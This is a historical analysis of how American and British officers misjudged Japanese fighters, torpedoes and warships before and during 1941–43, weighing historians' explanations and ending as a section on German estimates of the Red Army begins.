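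The shortage was due mainly to the war in Europe and the Middle East, but some leaders also hoped that a weak force would deter Japan. In January 1941 Robert Menzies, the Australian prime minister, wrote in his diary that three fighter squadrons would have a great effect, "even Gladiators", which were obsolete biplanes (Museum of Australian Democracy, *29 January*).

Air Chief Marshal Sir Robert Brooke-Popham, who became commander-in-chief in the Far East in November 1940, had a low opinion of the Japanese army. After seeing some of its soldiers across the frontier from Hong Kong, he dismissed the idea that they could form an "intelligent fighting force". On the day war began, he declared "We are ready" in an order that was printed in The London Gazette.

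The order was meant to raise morale, so it is poor evidence of what he believed about his own forces. In the summer of 1941 he had told London that his ability to attack shipping was "deplorably weak" and that he could not sustain even the attacks he could make.

Air Vice-Marshal Pulford, who commanded the RAF in Malaya, had heard of the Zero but seriously underrated it. He told the press that he did not underrate Japanese airmen. But when someone compared them to the Italians, he replied that the RAF had won control of the air in the Middle East against larger Italian numbers, and he expected it to do the same against Japan. Airminded's *Score Zero* quotes a report of his remarks, in which he called the "O" naval fighter (the Zero) one of Japan's best and said that his Brewster Buffaloes would have no difficulty with it.

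Better information had reached Singapore. In July 1941 someone there translated a detailed Chinese description of the Zero. On 2 September the Air Ministry sent its own information to the Far Eastern Combined Bureau, the intelligence centre that served all three forces, to forward to air headquarters, but it never arrived there. The Chinese report was probably lost in the backlog at a makeshift intelligence section that air headquarters set up in October.

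RAF pilots were told that the Buffalo was faster and better than any Japanese fighter, and that no Japanese fighter could reach 20,000 feet. They based their tactics on this. A Chinese data sheet listed the Zero's ceiling as nearly 36,000 feet.

British testers had measured the Buffalo's performance by 3 July 1941. In an appendix to his despatch, Brooke-Popham later compared their results with official intelligence on the Zero. FEPOW Family's *Performance of the Buffalo Single Seater* reproduces the appendix, and the table also includes American measurements of a captured Zero.

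| | Buffalo, British tests | Zero, British intelligence | Zero, American tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb to 13,000 feet | 6.1 minutes | 4.3 minutes | Not given |
| Speed at 10,000 feet | About 270 mph | 315 mph | 305 mph |
| Speed at 20,000 feet | 292 mph | 295 mph | About 321 mph (interpolated) |

British intelligence probably got some of its figures from the Chinese, whose data sheet gives the same climbing time and a top speed only one mile an hour lower.

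According to the British figures, the Zero and the Buffalo were almost equally fast at 20,000 feet. The American tests of a captured Zero give it a lead of nearly 30 miles an hour at that height, even though the aircraft was not in the best condition. The real gap was probably wider, because Brooke-Popham found that Buffaloes in Malaya could not reach 292 miles an hour.

### The first combats

Japan opened the war with surprise attacks. In the Philippines, its bombers and fighters destroyed half of the American Far East Air Force's aircraft, including 17 of its 35 B-17 bombers, according to a history published by the US Department of Defense. The official history *Royal New Zealand Air Force* records that radar detected the first raid on Singapore 130 miles away, but communications broke down and the city's lights stayed on. These attacks showed that Japan could organise long-range raids,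 but they were a poor test of its aircraft because many of the American losses were on the ground.

A better test of the estimates came on 10 December 1941, when land-based Japanese torpedo bombers sank the British warships *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse* off Malaya. *Japan Strikes* lists the Navy Type 96, or G3M, among the torpedo bombers that Japan used in the region. The American attachés had examined a G3M for an hour in 1939 without realising that it could carry torpedoes.

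The air fighting over Malaya is harder to interpret. In an official report printed in The London Gazette (1948), Air Vice-Marshal Sir Paul Maltby estimated that Buffaloes had shot down 30 Japanese aircraft and that Hurricanes, which arrived later, had shot down about 100, with 45 Hurricanes lost from all causes. Those figures would suggest that the Hurricane did well, whereas *Japan Strikes* rates the Zero as more than a match for it except at 20,000 feet. Maltby's totals may be too high, however, since airmen on both sides had greatly exaggerated their victories in the Battle of Britain. If the Hurricanes shot down only half as many aircraft as he estimated, they destroyed about 50 for their 45 losses. Many of their opponents were also army fighters or bombers, so the figures are weak evidence of how the Hurricane compared with the Zero.

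American pilots quickly learned to respect the Zero. Joe Foss, a leading fighter pilot, told his men that a pilot flying alone who met a Zero at the same height should consider himself outnumbered and go home. American pilots also developed tactics against it. In one, a Wildcat pilot let a Zero fire at the armour behind his seat while another Wildcat attacked the Zero.

In July 1942 the crew of an American patrol aircraft spotted a nearly intact Zero on Akutan Island, Alaska, where it had crashed the month before. The navy repaired and flew it, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Captured Zero Fighters Yielded Intelligence for Allies*. Frederick Trapnell, who oversaw the tests, said the results matched the general impression pilots had already reported.

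### Were the low estimates justified?

The historian A. D. Harvey argued in a 1999 article that Western observers had mostly been right to dismiss the tactics and technology of Japan's air forces. He thought Japanese aviation contributed less to the conquest of Malaya, Burma and the Philippines than it appeared to, and that writers had confused matters by treating the army and navy air forces as one. The British noticed that Japanese army airmen often failed to protect their own troops. In Burma, these airmen had their most striking successes against the civilian services that supported the British army.

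Pyke accepts that Harvey's main argument has some merit, but finds many oversimplifications and factual errors in it. One is that Harvey compares aircraft speeds without considering altitude enough. In the British figures, the Zero is 45 miles an hour faster than the Buffalo at 10,000 feet but only three miles an hour faster at 20,000, so comparing them at a single altitude can be misleading.

Harvey usefully distinguishes between Japan's army and navy air forces. In the border war of 1939, Soviet airmen heavily defeated the army's air force, which lost about 500 aircraft and 150 pilots, according to *Air War, 1939-41*. The army's longest-range bombers could operate only about 500 miles from base, compared with about 800 for the navy's. In the Philippines, the navy had the larger role mainly because army aircraft lacked the range, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Japanese Naval Air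 Operations Philippines Invasion*. The navy supplied 304 of the 496 aircraft assigned to the invasion, including 108 Zeros.

But the clearest American and British mistakes were about the navy's aircraft. The army's weaknesses cannot justify telling RAF pilots that the Buffalo was better than any Japanese fighter, or believing that the G3M was a copy of a German aircraft. Harvey's defence is also stronger for the estimates of 1937 than for those of 1941. By then, American officers had seen detailed reports on the A5M, the B5N and the Zero, and the British in Singapore had a translated description of the Zero.

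## American estimates of Japanese torpedoes, night fighting and warships

American officers also underrated the Japanese navy's torpedoes. The best, the Type 93, entered service in 1935 and at full speed ran more than three times as far as the torpedo on American destroyers. The Office of Naval Intelligence, the US Navy's intelligence staff, did not acknowledge even the Type 93's diameter until April 1943, 16 months into the war with Japan.

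### The Type 93

Most torpedoes of the time burned fuel in compressed air. Only about 21 per cent of air is oxygen, and most of the rest is nitrogen, which fills the tank without helping the fuel burn and leaves a trail of bubbles. Japanese engineers used pure oxygen, so a tank of the same size held nearly five times as much oxygen. The exhaust was mostly steam and carbon dioxide, which dissolve in seawater, so the torpedo left very little wake.

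The Japanese began experimenting with compressed oxygen in 1924 and had several accidental explosions before they learned to start a torpedo's engine on ordinary air and switch gradually to oxygen. The US Navy historian Samuel Cox writes in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (2017) that the American and British navies had also tried oxygen but had largely given it up as too dangerous. Japan persisted because naval treaties kept its battle fleet smaller than America's, and a torpedo gave a small ship a chance of crippling a battleship.

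Hill (2009), in *The Solomons Campaign*, compares the Type 93 with the Mark 15, the standard American destroyer torpedo.

| | Mark 15 | Type 93 |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter | 21 inches | 24 inches |
| Length | 24 feet | 29 feet 6 inches |
| Weight | 3,841 lb | 5,952 lb |
| Explosive charge | 825 lb | 1,080 lb |
| Range at highest speed | 6,000 yards at 45 knots | 21,900 yards at 48–50 knots |
| Range at middle speed | 10,000 yards at 33.5 knots | 35,000 yards at 40–42 knots |
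| Range at lowest speed | 15,000 yards at 26.5 knots | 43,700 yards at 36–38 knots |

The longest ranges were useful only against a ship that held its course. At 49 knots a torpedo takes about 13 minutes to run 21,900 yards, and in that time a ship steaming at 20 knots moves more than four nautical miles. In practice the Japanese usually fired from 6 to 11 nautical miles away, and the Americans from within 5.

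### How the torpedo stayed hidden

In March 1937 the American naval attaché in Tokyo and his assistant inspected Japan's main torpedo school for the first time. Pyke shows that their hosts lied in answer to direct questions. The Japanese said that their navy had not adopted any successful innovation, had built an electric torpedo but abandoned it, and was not experimenting with other torpedoes that left no track. Japanese submarines had carried an electric torpedo since 1932, and the Type 93 had been in service for two years.

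The Americans then asked about torpedoes wider than 21 inches. The Japanese said these would be cumbersome and would not fit on destroyers. They hurried their visitors over to a 21-inch torpedo and said destroyers used that one. In fact, Japan had been building cruisers armed with 24-inch torpedoes since the early 1920s, and destroyers armed with them since the middle of the decade.

The visitors accepted these answers, which agreed with the common American belief that Japan could only copy foreign technology. American officers interpreted later evidence the same way. In September 1939 they received a report that Japan had bought a large number of 21-inch torpedoes through the Italian government. Japanese submarines and very old destroyers did use that size, but the officers took the purchase as a sign that all of Japan's cruisers and destroyers used it too.

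By April 1940 the attaché's office had received several reports of 24-inch torpedoes. The attaché could not verify any of them, but he told Washington that the number of sources "appears to be significant" and that it should take the reports seriously.

Washington may have received much better information that year. According to Samuel Cox, a Japanese volunteer gave the attaché details of the oxygen torpedo. The Office of Naval Intelligence passed them to the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the navy's weapons, and called the source "impeccable". The bureau dismissed the report because it did not believe Japan could have built a better torpedo than the bureau's own, and because it thought compressed oxygen too dangerous to use.

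Hill tells the same story, citing a book by the historian Richard Aldrich. The two versions are so similar that they probably share an origin, so they should not count as independent confirmation. If the story is true, Japanese secrecy does not fully explain the American mistake, because the bureau also assumed that the Japanese could not have solved a problem its own engineers had not.

After Japan surrendered, an American naval officer, Captain Allan Dunning, reported from Tokyo that the torpedo was better than any American or British design. Time wrote that he had concluded Japan had not needed German help to build it.

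### Counting tubes and reloads

American officers often compared the two navies by counting their weapons, including their torpedo tubes. In October 1942 they estimated that each Japanese heavy cruiser of the Takao class had eight 21-inch tubes. According to Pyke, each ship actually had sixteen 24-inch tubes, because its mounts held four tubes each instead of two.

The Office of Naval Intelligence's wartime handbook also left out the spare torpedoes on almost all Japanese ships. Hill says cruisers typically carried 16 to 24 torpedoes in all. The table is based on the top of that range for a Takao-class ship, and on the assumption that the Americans expected each Japanese torpedo to carry the same charge as their own.

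| Takao-class cruiser | Torpedoes | Total explosive |
|---|---|---|
| American estimate: 8 tubes, no reloads | 8 | 6,600 lb |
| 16 tubes, no reloads | 16 | 17,280 lb |
| 16 tubes and 8 reloads | 24 | 25,920 lb |

The ship could therefore deliver almost four times as much explosive as the Americans expected. The number of tubes accounts for a factor of two, the reloads for 1.5, and the larger charge for 1.31. With a spare for every tube, which Hill describes as the general rule, the ship would have had 32 torpedoes.

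In December 1923 a Japanese ordnance specialist at the Sasebo naval base told the American attaché that cruisers and destroyers carried at least one spare torpedo for each tube. He spoke so openly that the attaché suspected a "clever ruse", but the statement was true, unlike the one American officers believed in 1937. In 1940 the attaché reported that Japan's cruisers and destroyers carried three torpedoes for every tube. Washington ignored the report. The figure was probably too high, but it should have drawn attention to the reloads.

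Only the Japanese navy could reload its torpedo tubes quickly during a battle. Pyke says reloading took three to five minutes, while Hill says it took about 20. Even 20 minutes would have allowed a second attack in a long night action.

Puleston, the former director of naval intelligence, made the same mistake in a book published in 1941. He gave American destroyers the advantage over Japanese ones because they had more torpedo tubes. He assumed that the Japanese carried no reloads and that the two sides' torpedoes were equally good.

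Comparing two destroyers shows how this method could give the wrong answer. The American destroyer *Fletcher*, which fought off Guadalcanal in 1942, had ten torpedo tubes and no reloads. Japan's Fubuki-class destroyers had nine tubes. The comparison below assumes that the Japanese ship carried Type 93 torpedoes, with one reload per tube.

| | *Fletcher* | Fubuki class | Japanese figure as a multiple |
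|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Torpedoes carried | 10 | 18 | 1.8 |
| Total explosive | 8,250 lb | 19,440 lb | 2.4 |
| Range at highest speed | 6,000 yards | 21,900 yards | 3.7 |

Including cruisers would make the American position worse, because the US Navy had removed the torpedo tubes from its own.

Puleston also overrated American torpedoes. Samuel Cox explains that the navy never fired a production torpedo at a real target before the war, because torpedoes were expensive and scarce. It tested torpedoes with dummy warheads, which carried a camera in place of the magnetic sensor meant to set off the charge. These torpedoes were designed to pass beneath the target, and the testers counted doing so as a success. In combat, the submarine version ran about ten feet too deep, and its detonators often went off early or failed. The Mark 15 shared most of these faults.

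### Accurate reports on night training

The attachés were much better informed about how the Japanese trained. In October 1934 one reported that the fleet spent long periods under way at night, and that its cruisers and destroyers practised torpedo attacks realistically and "in a most strenuous manner". He thought this training, together with the sailors' courage and discipline, probably gave them confidence in night attacks. A reader put a question mark beside that paragraph of the report.

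Officials in Washington paid more attention as more reports arrived. In December 1935 the attaché had "little doubt" that Japanese light forces practised night attacks far more than American ones did. A report of January 1937 stressed surprise attacks at night, and someone underlined it heavily. The attaché got one useful answer when he visited the torpedo school that March. He asked why he could see no barges for firing practice torpedoes, and the Japanese said that cadets fired them from destroyers at sea.

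In 1936 the Japanese navy formed a Night Battle Force of fast battleships, cruisers and destroyers. It planned to surround the American battle fleet in darkness and fire about 130 torpedoes from long range. The destroyers would then move in to attack the survivors. Japanese lookouts had excellent binoculars, and their ships could fire parachute flares.

The US Navy did little in response. It had cut back realistic night training after September 1923, when seven destroyers ran aground at night on the California coast. Pyke cites research showing that the navy's night torpedo tactics hardly changed between 1920 and 1942. No interwar exercise trained American cruisers and destroyers to fight a similar force at night. Instead, they practised finding and torpedoing slow, brightly lit battleships. Under the navy's war instructions, destroyers were to open fire with guns and save their torpedoes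 for large ships.

Mirror imaging probably helps explain why accurate reports had so little effect. American officers expected daylight battles between battleships to decide a war, with smaller ships in support. Puleston assumed the Japanese organised their light forces in the same way. An officer who believed this could accept that Japan trained hard at night and still see no need to change American plans.

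### Savo Island and Tassafaronga

Allied ships first met the Type 93 torpedo in the Java Sea in February 1942. One sank a Dutch destroyer from about 22,000 yards, and others sank two Dutch cruisers the same night. These sinkings did not alert the American navy to the weapon's range.

On 9 August 1942, two days after American troops landed on Guadalcanal, a Japanese force under Admiral Mikawa attacked the ships protecting them. It sank four Allied heavy cruisers near Savo Island and damaged another cruiser and two destroyers, killing 1,023 men. Pyke considers this battle the clearest evidence of how badly the Americans had misjudged Japanese capabilities.

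Savo Island showed that American cruisers were unprepared for a night attack, although the attachés had warned that Japan trained for one. The battle is a weaker test of the torpedo estimates, because a torpedo range of 20,000 yards was of little help to Mikawa in such poor visibility. The U.S. Navy's *Variation on a Theme* describes overcast skies and haze in which nobody could identify the Japanese ships with certainty. The defenders also had problems unrelated to any estimate of Japan. War on the Rocks recounts that their British commander had not discussed a battle plan with his American captains, and that reports from search aircraft arrived too late.

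The battle of Tassafaronga, off Guadalcanal on 30 November 1942, tested the estimates of torpedo range more directly. An American force of five cruisers and six destroyers had radar and knew that Japanese ships were coming. The American plan, according to the Office of Naval Intelligence's *Solomon Islands Campaign* (1944), was for the leading destroyers to fire torpedoes first while the cruisers stayed more than 12,000 yards from the enemy. The cruisers would then open fire from 10,000 to 12,000 yards.

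The planners chose that distance to make the most of their radar. It was just beyond the range at which American ships normally used torpedoes, but only about half the range of a Type 93 at full speed.

The American cruisers opened fire at 11.21 p.m., at ranges of about 8,700 to 11,500 yards. According to Samuel Cox's *The Battle of Tassafaronga* (2017), six Japanese destroyers held their gunfire and launched 44 torpedoes in about ten minutes. Two hit the *Minneapolis* at 11.27, and a third blew the bow off the *New Orleans* within a minute. Another hit the *Pensacola* at 11.39. The *Northampton* had been on the same course for nine minutes when two more hit it at 11.48, and it later sank. The battle killed 395 men on the four cruisers.

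The *Honolulu*, the only cruiser to zigzag, escaped unharmed. It had also passed on the far side of the burning ships, so zigzagging may not explain its escape. The Japanese lost one destroyer, though American crews thought they had sunk at least half a dozen ships.

Better estimates of the Type 93 would have given the captains a strong reason to keep changing course. But the Mark 15 could also run 10,000 yards at its middle speed, so a steady course would have been risky even against American torpedoes. The battle did not test the estimates of reloads, because the six destroyers had left their spare torpedoes behind to make room for supplies.

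Americans continued to underestimate the range of Japanese torpedoes after the defeat at Tassafaronga. The American commander, Admiral Wright, wrote that torpedoes with the speed and range of America's own were unlikely to have done such damage, according to Rebellion Research's *Battle of Tassafaronga*. This should have suggested that Japan had better torpedoes, but American officers in these battles sometimes blamed submarines they had not seen, which looks like confirmation bias.

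The Destroyer History Foundation says the causes of the defeat remained obscure and that the navy lost the use of four more cruisers in similar battles in July 1943. By then, American forces had recovered intact Type 93s from the Guadalcanal campaign, but Hill says nobody hurried to tell the crews what the torpedo could do.

Poor tactics and inexperience also contributed to these losses. Mahnken's *Asymmetric Warfare at Sea* (2011) notes that the US Navy lost all but one of the campaign's major engagements despite having better technology overall, including radar. Over the whole war, Type 93s sank seven American cruisers, nine destroyers and an aircraft carrier that its crew had already abandoned.

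### The rearmed Mogami class

American estimates of Japanese warships depended heavily on what attachés could see in port. In April 1940 the attaché in Tokyo reported that Japan had replaced the 6-inch guns of its Mogami-class cruisers with ten 8-inch guns. Observers had seen the new guns on two of the ships. He added, correctly, that Japan had designed the class for this change and had fitted the smaller guns only to satisfy the naval treaties.

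The Bureau of Ordnance immediately rejected his report, saying that the ships could not bear the weight of the new turrets. The bureau had some grounds for thinking so, since Japan had announced the class as 8,500-ton light cruisers. During the *Mogami*'s trials in 1935, welds had failed, the hull had distorted, and two turrets had stopped turning properly. Foreign writers had heard about these failures and ridiculed the ship.

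But Japan had since rebuilt the class, replacing nearly all the welded joints with riveted ones. The ships now displaced almost 13,000 tons, about 50 percent more than the announced figure. The bureau's calculation may have been right for the design it assumed, but that design was out of date. Its engineers gave the calculation more weight than a sighting that contradicted it.

Puleston repeated the old figures in 1941. The Americans learned the truth only after the battle of Midway in June 1942, when they photographed the burning wreck of the *Mikuma*, one of the four ships in the class. They also used the photographs to estimate its displacement accurately.

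### Real battleships and imaginary cruisers

Japan took much greater care to hide the *Yamato* and *Musashi*, the largest battleships ever built. It disguised their cost in the naval budget as spending on destroyers that did not exist. At Nagasaki, builders put up large curtains and a warehouse to block the view from the American consulate.

American estimates of the ships' tonnage rose but remained too low. In January 1938 the naval attaché thought they would not greatly exceed 35,000 tons. After reviewing reports from abroad and asking other attachés, he accepted that they would be considerably larger. The estimate was 40,000 to 43,000 tons by October 1939 and still only 45,000 in December 1944, when the true figure was 64,000.

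The Americans also expected 16-inch guns, the size on their own new battleships, but the Japanese guns were 18.1 inches. Puleston thought rumours of 18-inch guns "improbable". American estimates were more accurate when they drew on direct evidence. In 1936 the Americans intercepted radio messages from the speed trials of an older battleship, the *Nagato*, and learned that it could make 25 knots instead of the 23.5 they had assumed.

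American intelligence underrated these battleships, but it also accepted reports of large cruisers that Japan had neither designed nor begun to build. The reports described ships of about 17,000 tons with eight 11-inch guns. A British report of May 1941, based on an informant at the Yokosuka dockyard, included a sketch of one. American officers graded several such reports "reliable".

Pyke says that the United States ordered six Alaska-class large cruisers in response. The dates do not support so simple an explanation. The two reports he cites are from February and May 1941, but the navy ordered the cruisers in September 1940, according to the Naval Historical Center's *Alaska Class (CB-1 through CB-6), 1941 Building Program*. It had been considering such ships since 1938. A March 1940 design drawing in the Naval Historical Center's *Heavy Cruiser Study* shows the smallest version under consideration,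 at 15,750 tons.

The Naval Historical Center says that the navy ordered the new ships partly as a precaution after earlier rumours of Japanese "super cruisers". But the navy also wanted them to protect aircraft carriers and to operate independently against enemy ships, so it might have ordered them even without the rumours.

Japan then learned of the Alaska class and planned large cruisers of its own. Pyke counts six, while the Naval Historical Center mentions plans for two in 1941. Both figures may be right, because the six belonged to two successive building programmes. Japan never began building any of them.

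## Why Japan was misjudged, and how much it mattered

Historians disagree about why American and British officers underrated Japan's aircraft and torpedoes. According to Pyke, most writers before 1990 blamed racism. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, wrote in 1986 that intelligence had little to do with how Americans judged Japan before December 1941, and blamed "racism and rationalism" instead. John Dower argued the same year, in a book on race in the Pacific War, that American contempt for Japanese abilities led directly to disasters.

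Historians who later read more of the original reports found racism too simple an explanation. John Ferris, who supervised Pyke's thesis, treats it as one factor among several. He notes that many Western assessments of the Japanese army were strikingly accurate, while estimates of Japan's high-technology forces were regularly too low. If general contempt for the Japanese were the cause, it should have lowered both sets of estimates. Thomas Mahnken stresses mirror imaging, Japanese secrecy and the speed of technological change. Pyke argues that secrecy came first, and that officers who could not get evidence relied instead on stereotypes, old beliefs and mirror imaging.

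The historian Douglas Ford puts the causes in a different order for Britain. He finds that the British held Japanese forces in contempt before December 1941, and that their misjudgment was made worse by secrecy and by never having fought the Japanese.

### Prejudice and access

Pyke's main evidence is a comparison of reports from the 1920s and 1930s. American officers were already writing prejudiced reports in the 1920s. One wrote in 1920 that the Japanese "originate practically nothing" and made inferior copies, and a 1927 summary prepared for Congress called Japanese sailors less intelligent than American ones. Yet reports from the same decade on Japanese aircraft, factories and pilot numbers were accurate. Pyke argues that if prejudice had decided what officers concluded, the reports of 1922 should have been as wrong as those of 1938.

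The Americans lost most of their access to Japanese naval sites in the early 1930s. In December 1930 they toured the Tateyama naval air station four months after it opened, and their guide talked freely about it. In January 1932 their escort would make only small talk, and by December 1933 they could enter just one hangar. At the Sasebo navy yard in 1930, the attaché asked a man working on a new destroyer about its propellers, and the Japanese officer in charge joined in and told him their pitch. After 1931 the Americans did not inspect Sasebo for almost five years, and in 1936 the attaché complained that he had learned nothing of value there. Even Japan's German allies saw little, and in 1942 they were still illustrating articles about Japanese victories with old photographs of biplanes.

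The comparison does not show whether accuracy fell because officers lost their evidence or because a prejudice they had held all along was no longer true. In the 1920s Japan did mostly copy foreign aircraft, so an officer who relied on prejudice would have written much the same as one who had toured the factories. Japan stopped relying mainly on copies in the mid-1930s, just as it was closing its bases to visitors.

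Reports on Japanese sailors help separate these explanations, because Americans could still sometimes watch them at work. Pyke concedes that stereotypes influenced these reports even when officers had seen the crews. In 1936 the attaché watched a naval review go exactly to plan. He concluded that any late change would have upset the "unimaginative Japanese mind", although reviews are always scripted.

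But observation could also show officers that a stereotype was wrong, even though it did not remove their prejudice. In 1928 an attaché thought one gun crew's drill was so rigid that it would break down if men were hit. Nine years later, another attaché watched a crew practise with some men playing dead, and the others took over their jobs perfectly.

### Correct reports that officers rejected

Japanese secrecy cannot directly explain why American officers doubted or ignored correct reports that had already reached Washington. By early 1941 those reports included a sighting of the Mogami class's new guns, a warning about spare torpedoes and a description of the Zero from an officer who had sat in one.

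Japanese secrecy made good reports rare and hard to check. They arrived among hundreds of others claiming that Japan could not innovate, and some false reports were graded "reliable", including one that described the Zero as having two engines. When the Japanese were more open, officers could settle such questions by seeing the equipment themselves. In 1929 the attaché got close enough to a new heavy cruiser, the *Haguro*, to correct American drawings of its class. A similar visit to a Mogami-class ship in 1940 would probably have ended the argument about its guns.

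A lack of evidence explains why officers fell back on their beliefs, but not why those beliefs were so unflattering. If that had been the only problem, they would probably have overrated Japanese weapons about as often as they underrated them. They did sometimes overrate Japan, as with the large cruisers that never existed. But most of their mistaken estimates of aircraft, torpedoes and warship tonnage were too low, most likely because of prejudice and mirror imaging. Mirror imaging may have mattered more than racism for the torpedoes and the Mogami class, because the Bureau of Ordnance relied on its own engineers' ideas of what was possible.

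The attachés in Tokyo were often more careful than their readers in Washington. In 1935 Moffett, the American engine specialist, called Japanese mechanics "lamentably poor" and said that enlisted men seemed stupid. The attaché forwarded these remarks but warned that Moffett's interpreter had struggled with technical explanations, which might have coloured Moffett's opinion. Pyke thinks the attaché was wrong to discount such a well-informed witness. Still, the warning suggests that the attaché was not eager to believe the worst of the Japanese.

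### What the same observers got right

If secrecy was the main cause of the errors, the Americans should have done well on subjects Japan left in the open, such as industry. Japan's parliament, the Diet, debated budgets in public, newspapers reported on factories, and American naval and commercial attachés worked together on economic reports. In 1937 American officers used naval budgets alone to compile a list of Japan's warships that was almost entirely correct. The main exception came when Japan hid the cost of its two giant battleships in those budgets.

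The Americans also understood how much Japan depended on them. In 1927 they compared Japan's oil with its navy's likely consumption and found nowhere near enough for a long war. Japan got 80 to 90 per cent of its oil from the United States. In 1930 they reported that the Kawasaki company's aircraft factory in Kobe had about 200 machine tools, almost all American. A 1939 summary put the American share of Japan's imports at 45 per cent.

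The table sets some of these judgements beside later figures that Pyke collects.

| What American observers reported | What happened |
|---|---|
| Factories were slow to change to new aircraft (1925) | The navy had received only 14 J2M fighters six months after accepting the type for production |
| Industry lacked skilled workers (1936) | Japan trained about 30,000 technicians in 1941 and 40,000 in 1942, for all industries |
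| Pilot reserves barely met peacetime needs (1936) | The army had planned to train 1,700 pilots a year, but its schools were producing 750 when war began |
| Japan had no true reserve of aircraft (1937) | Before the battle of Midway in 1942, the navy stripped smaller carriers of aircraft to fill its larger ones |

The figure of 750 army pilots a year is hard to reconcile with the American official history's total of about 3,000 Japanese pilots trained in 1941. If both were right, the navy would have trained three times as many pilots as the army, so the larger total may include men at an earlier stage of training.

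Japan also fell far behind in production, as the Americans had expected. Between 1942 and 1945, American factories built 23,505 Hellcats and Corsairs, the US Navy's newer fighters. Japan built 9,793 fighters of comparable generations for its army and navy together, so those two American types alone outnumbered them by 2.4 to one.

These correct judgements were also unflattering, so a prejudiced observer might have reached them by luck, which makes the favourable ones better evidence. In June 1937 the American military attaché reported that Mitsubishi's aircraft works at Nagoya had added more than 2,000 employees in a year. He thought it could now produce on a large scale, with workmanship that compared very favourably with that of American plants. In 1932 another officer had noted the "remarkable strides" in aircraft building over the previous year. Americans could evidently recognise Japanese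 progress when they had good information about it. This supports Pyke's argument better than his comparison with the 1920s does.

Some of the industrial estimates may still have understated Japan's capacity. According to the American handbook of September 1940, Japan could keep up emergency aircraft production for only a few months because it lacked machine tools, materials and skilled labour. Pyke dates the near-collapse of the industry to the end of the war, almost five years later.

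### Was industry the judgement that mattered?

The historian Greg Kennedy argued in 2010 that British and American assessments of Japanese air power were correct overall. In his view, the most important question was whether Japan could maintain the numbers and quality of its air forces through a long campaign of attrition, and it could not. Pyke quotes him as saying that treating Japan's early successes as proof of effective air power is "to misunderstand fundamentally the core attributes of air power".

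The later course of the war supports Kennedy on attrition. The historian H. P. Willmott calculated that even if Japan had sunk every major American warship at the start of the war, lost none of its own and completed all its building plans, the United States would still have had the larger fleet by mid-1944.

Pyke agrees that the industrial judgement mattered most, but he disputes Kennedy's claim that from 1942 Japan could not design aircraft to compete with British and American ones. Several later Japanese fighters, including the J2M and the army's Ki-84, matched some of the best American types, but Japan could not build enough of them. The long war therefore justified American confidence about production, but not the belief that Japanese designers lacked originality.

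Kennedy's standard also suits a country that can survive losing the opening campaign. The United States could, but the garrisons of Singapore and the Philippines surrendered in February and May 1942. Their commanders needed to know how far a Japanese fighter could fly in the winter of 1941–42, and an accurate forecast of Japan's 1944 production was of no use to them.

Accurate estimates of industry could even encourage errors about weapons. In a book on American naval intelligence, Douglas Ford argues that knowing about Japan's economic weakness made the Americans more willing to dismiss its navy. The same weakness gave Japan a reason to attack. *Realistic Caution and Ambivalent Optimism*, a study of American preparations for war with Japan, describes a December 1940 memorandum by the secretaries of state, war and navy. They thought Japan's leaders were considering conquering Southeast Asia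 for its oil and other resources, and that an attack on the Philippines was possible but less likely.

### What the errors cost

Pyke considers the errors about Japanese weapons and tactics only a minor cause of the defeats of 1941–42. He gives more weight to surprise and to the weakness of the forces facing Japan.

Surprise caused most of the damage at Pearl Harbor, the American naval base in Hawaii that Japanese carrier aircraft attacked on 7 December 1941. The army had stood down its anti-aircraft guns and parked its aircraft in rows to protect them from sabotage. The battleships had manned only a quarter of their heavy anti-aircraft guns. Pyke cites the historian Alan Zimm, who argues that even 40 minutes' warning would have come close to crippling the attack. Even a perfect estimate of Japanese aircraft would not have put crews at those guns, but some witnesses thought at first that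 they were watching a drill because they had a low opinion of Japan.

The Americans expected war. On 27 November the Navy Department had sent its Pacific forces a "war warning" that named the Philippines, the Thai or Kra peninsula and possibly Borneo as targets. *More to the Story* (Stobie, 2007) points out that Japan attacked all these places within about a week of opening the war, and argues that American intelligence understood Japan's intentions better than its reputation suggests. But the warning did not mention Hawaii, and it did not prevent Japan from destroying many aircraft on the ground in the Philippines. The surprise there and at Singapore was worse because the defenders had underestimated how far Japanese aircraft could fly to attack.

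In Malaya, the weakness of the defence mattered more than the misjudgement of Japan. The RAF in the Far East had far fewer aircraft than local commanders had asked for. Ferris considers the loss of Singapore "almost inevitable" given Japan's superiority in the region. *Out Generalled, Outwitted and Outfought*, an article on the Malayan campaign, reports the historian Woodburn Kirby's similar view that by early 1942 nothing could have saved the garrison. Kotani writes in *Japanese Intelligence in WWII* that Japanese historians put less weight on Allied intelligence failures than Western historians do. They generally credit the Japanese army's repeated training, and note that the army faced colonial garrisons made up mainly of local soldiers.

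Underrating Japan may have made it easier for leaders to leave the region poorly defended, since some hoped that a few obsolete fighters would deter an attack. But Britain was already fighting Germany and Italy, and the United States had begun to rearm only in the late 1930s. Better estimates would have strengthened the case for reinforcements, but they would not have made more aircraft available.

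The errors about weapons did lead to deaths in combat. Pyke cites the writer John Toland, who says that American fighter pilots in the Philippines did not know how to fight the Zero because officers had not believed details about it or passed them on. In Malaya, RAF pilots chose their tactics believing that the Buffalo was the better aircraft. These mistakes did not last long, because pilots who survived an encounter with a Zero could describe what it did.

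The error about torpedoes lasted much longer. Pyke says surprise and confusion mattered more than poor estimates at Savo Island and Tassafaronga. This is convincing for Savo Island, but less so for Tassafaronga, where the Americans were expecting the Japanese and opened fire first.

Pyke concludes that underrating Japanese air power did the Americans more harm than their mediocre estimates of the Japanese navy. That is probably true of the shock to the public and the armed forces in December 1941. But the error in the torpedo estimate may have caused the loss of more ships and men, because it went uncorrected into 1943.

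## German estimates of the Red Army and Soviet industry, 1940–1941

When Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, it had a fairly accurate count of the divisions in its path, and its generals expected to win in about three months. They had estimated the Red Army's existing strength much better than the Soviet Union's ability to replace losses. By August they were fighting divisions formed since the invasion began.

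### Foreign Armies East

The German count of Soviet forces came from Foreign Armies East, the section of the army's General Staff that studied the Soviet Union. Lieutenant Colonel Eberhard Kinzel headed the section. Hitler asked the army for an invasion plan on 21 July 1940, a month after defeating France. By 26 July Kinzel had given data on Soviet troop positions to Franz Halder, the chief of the General Staff.

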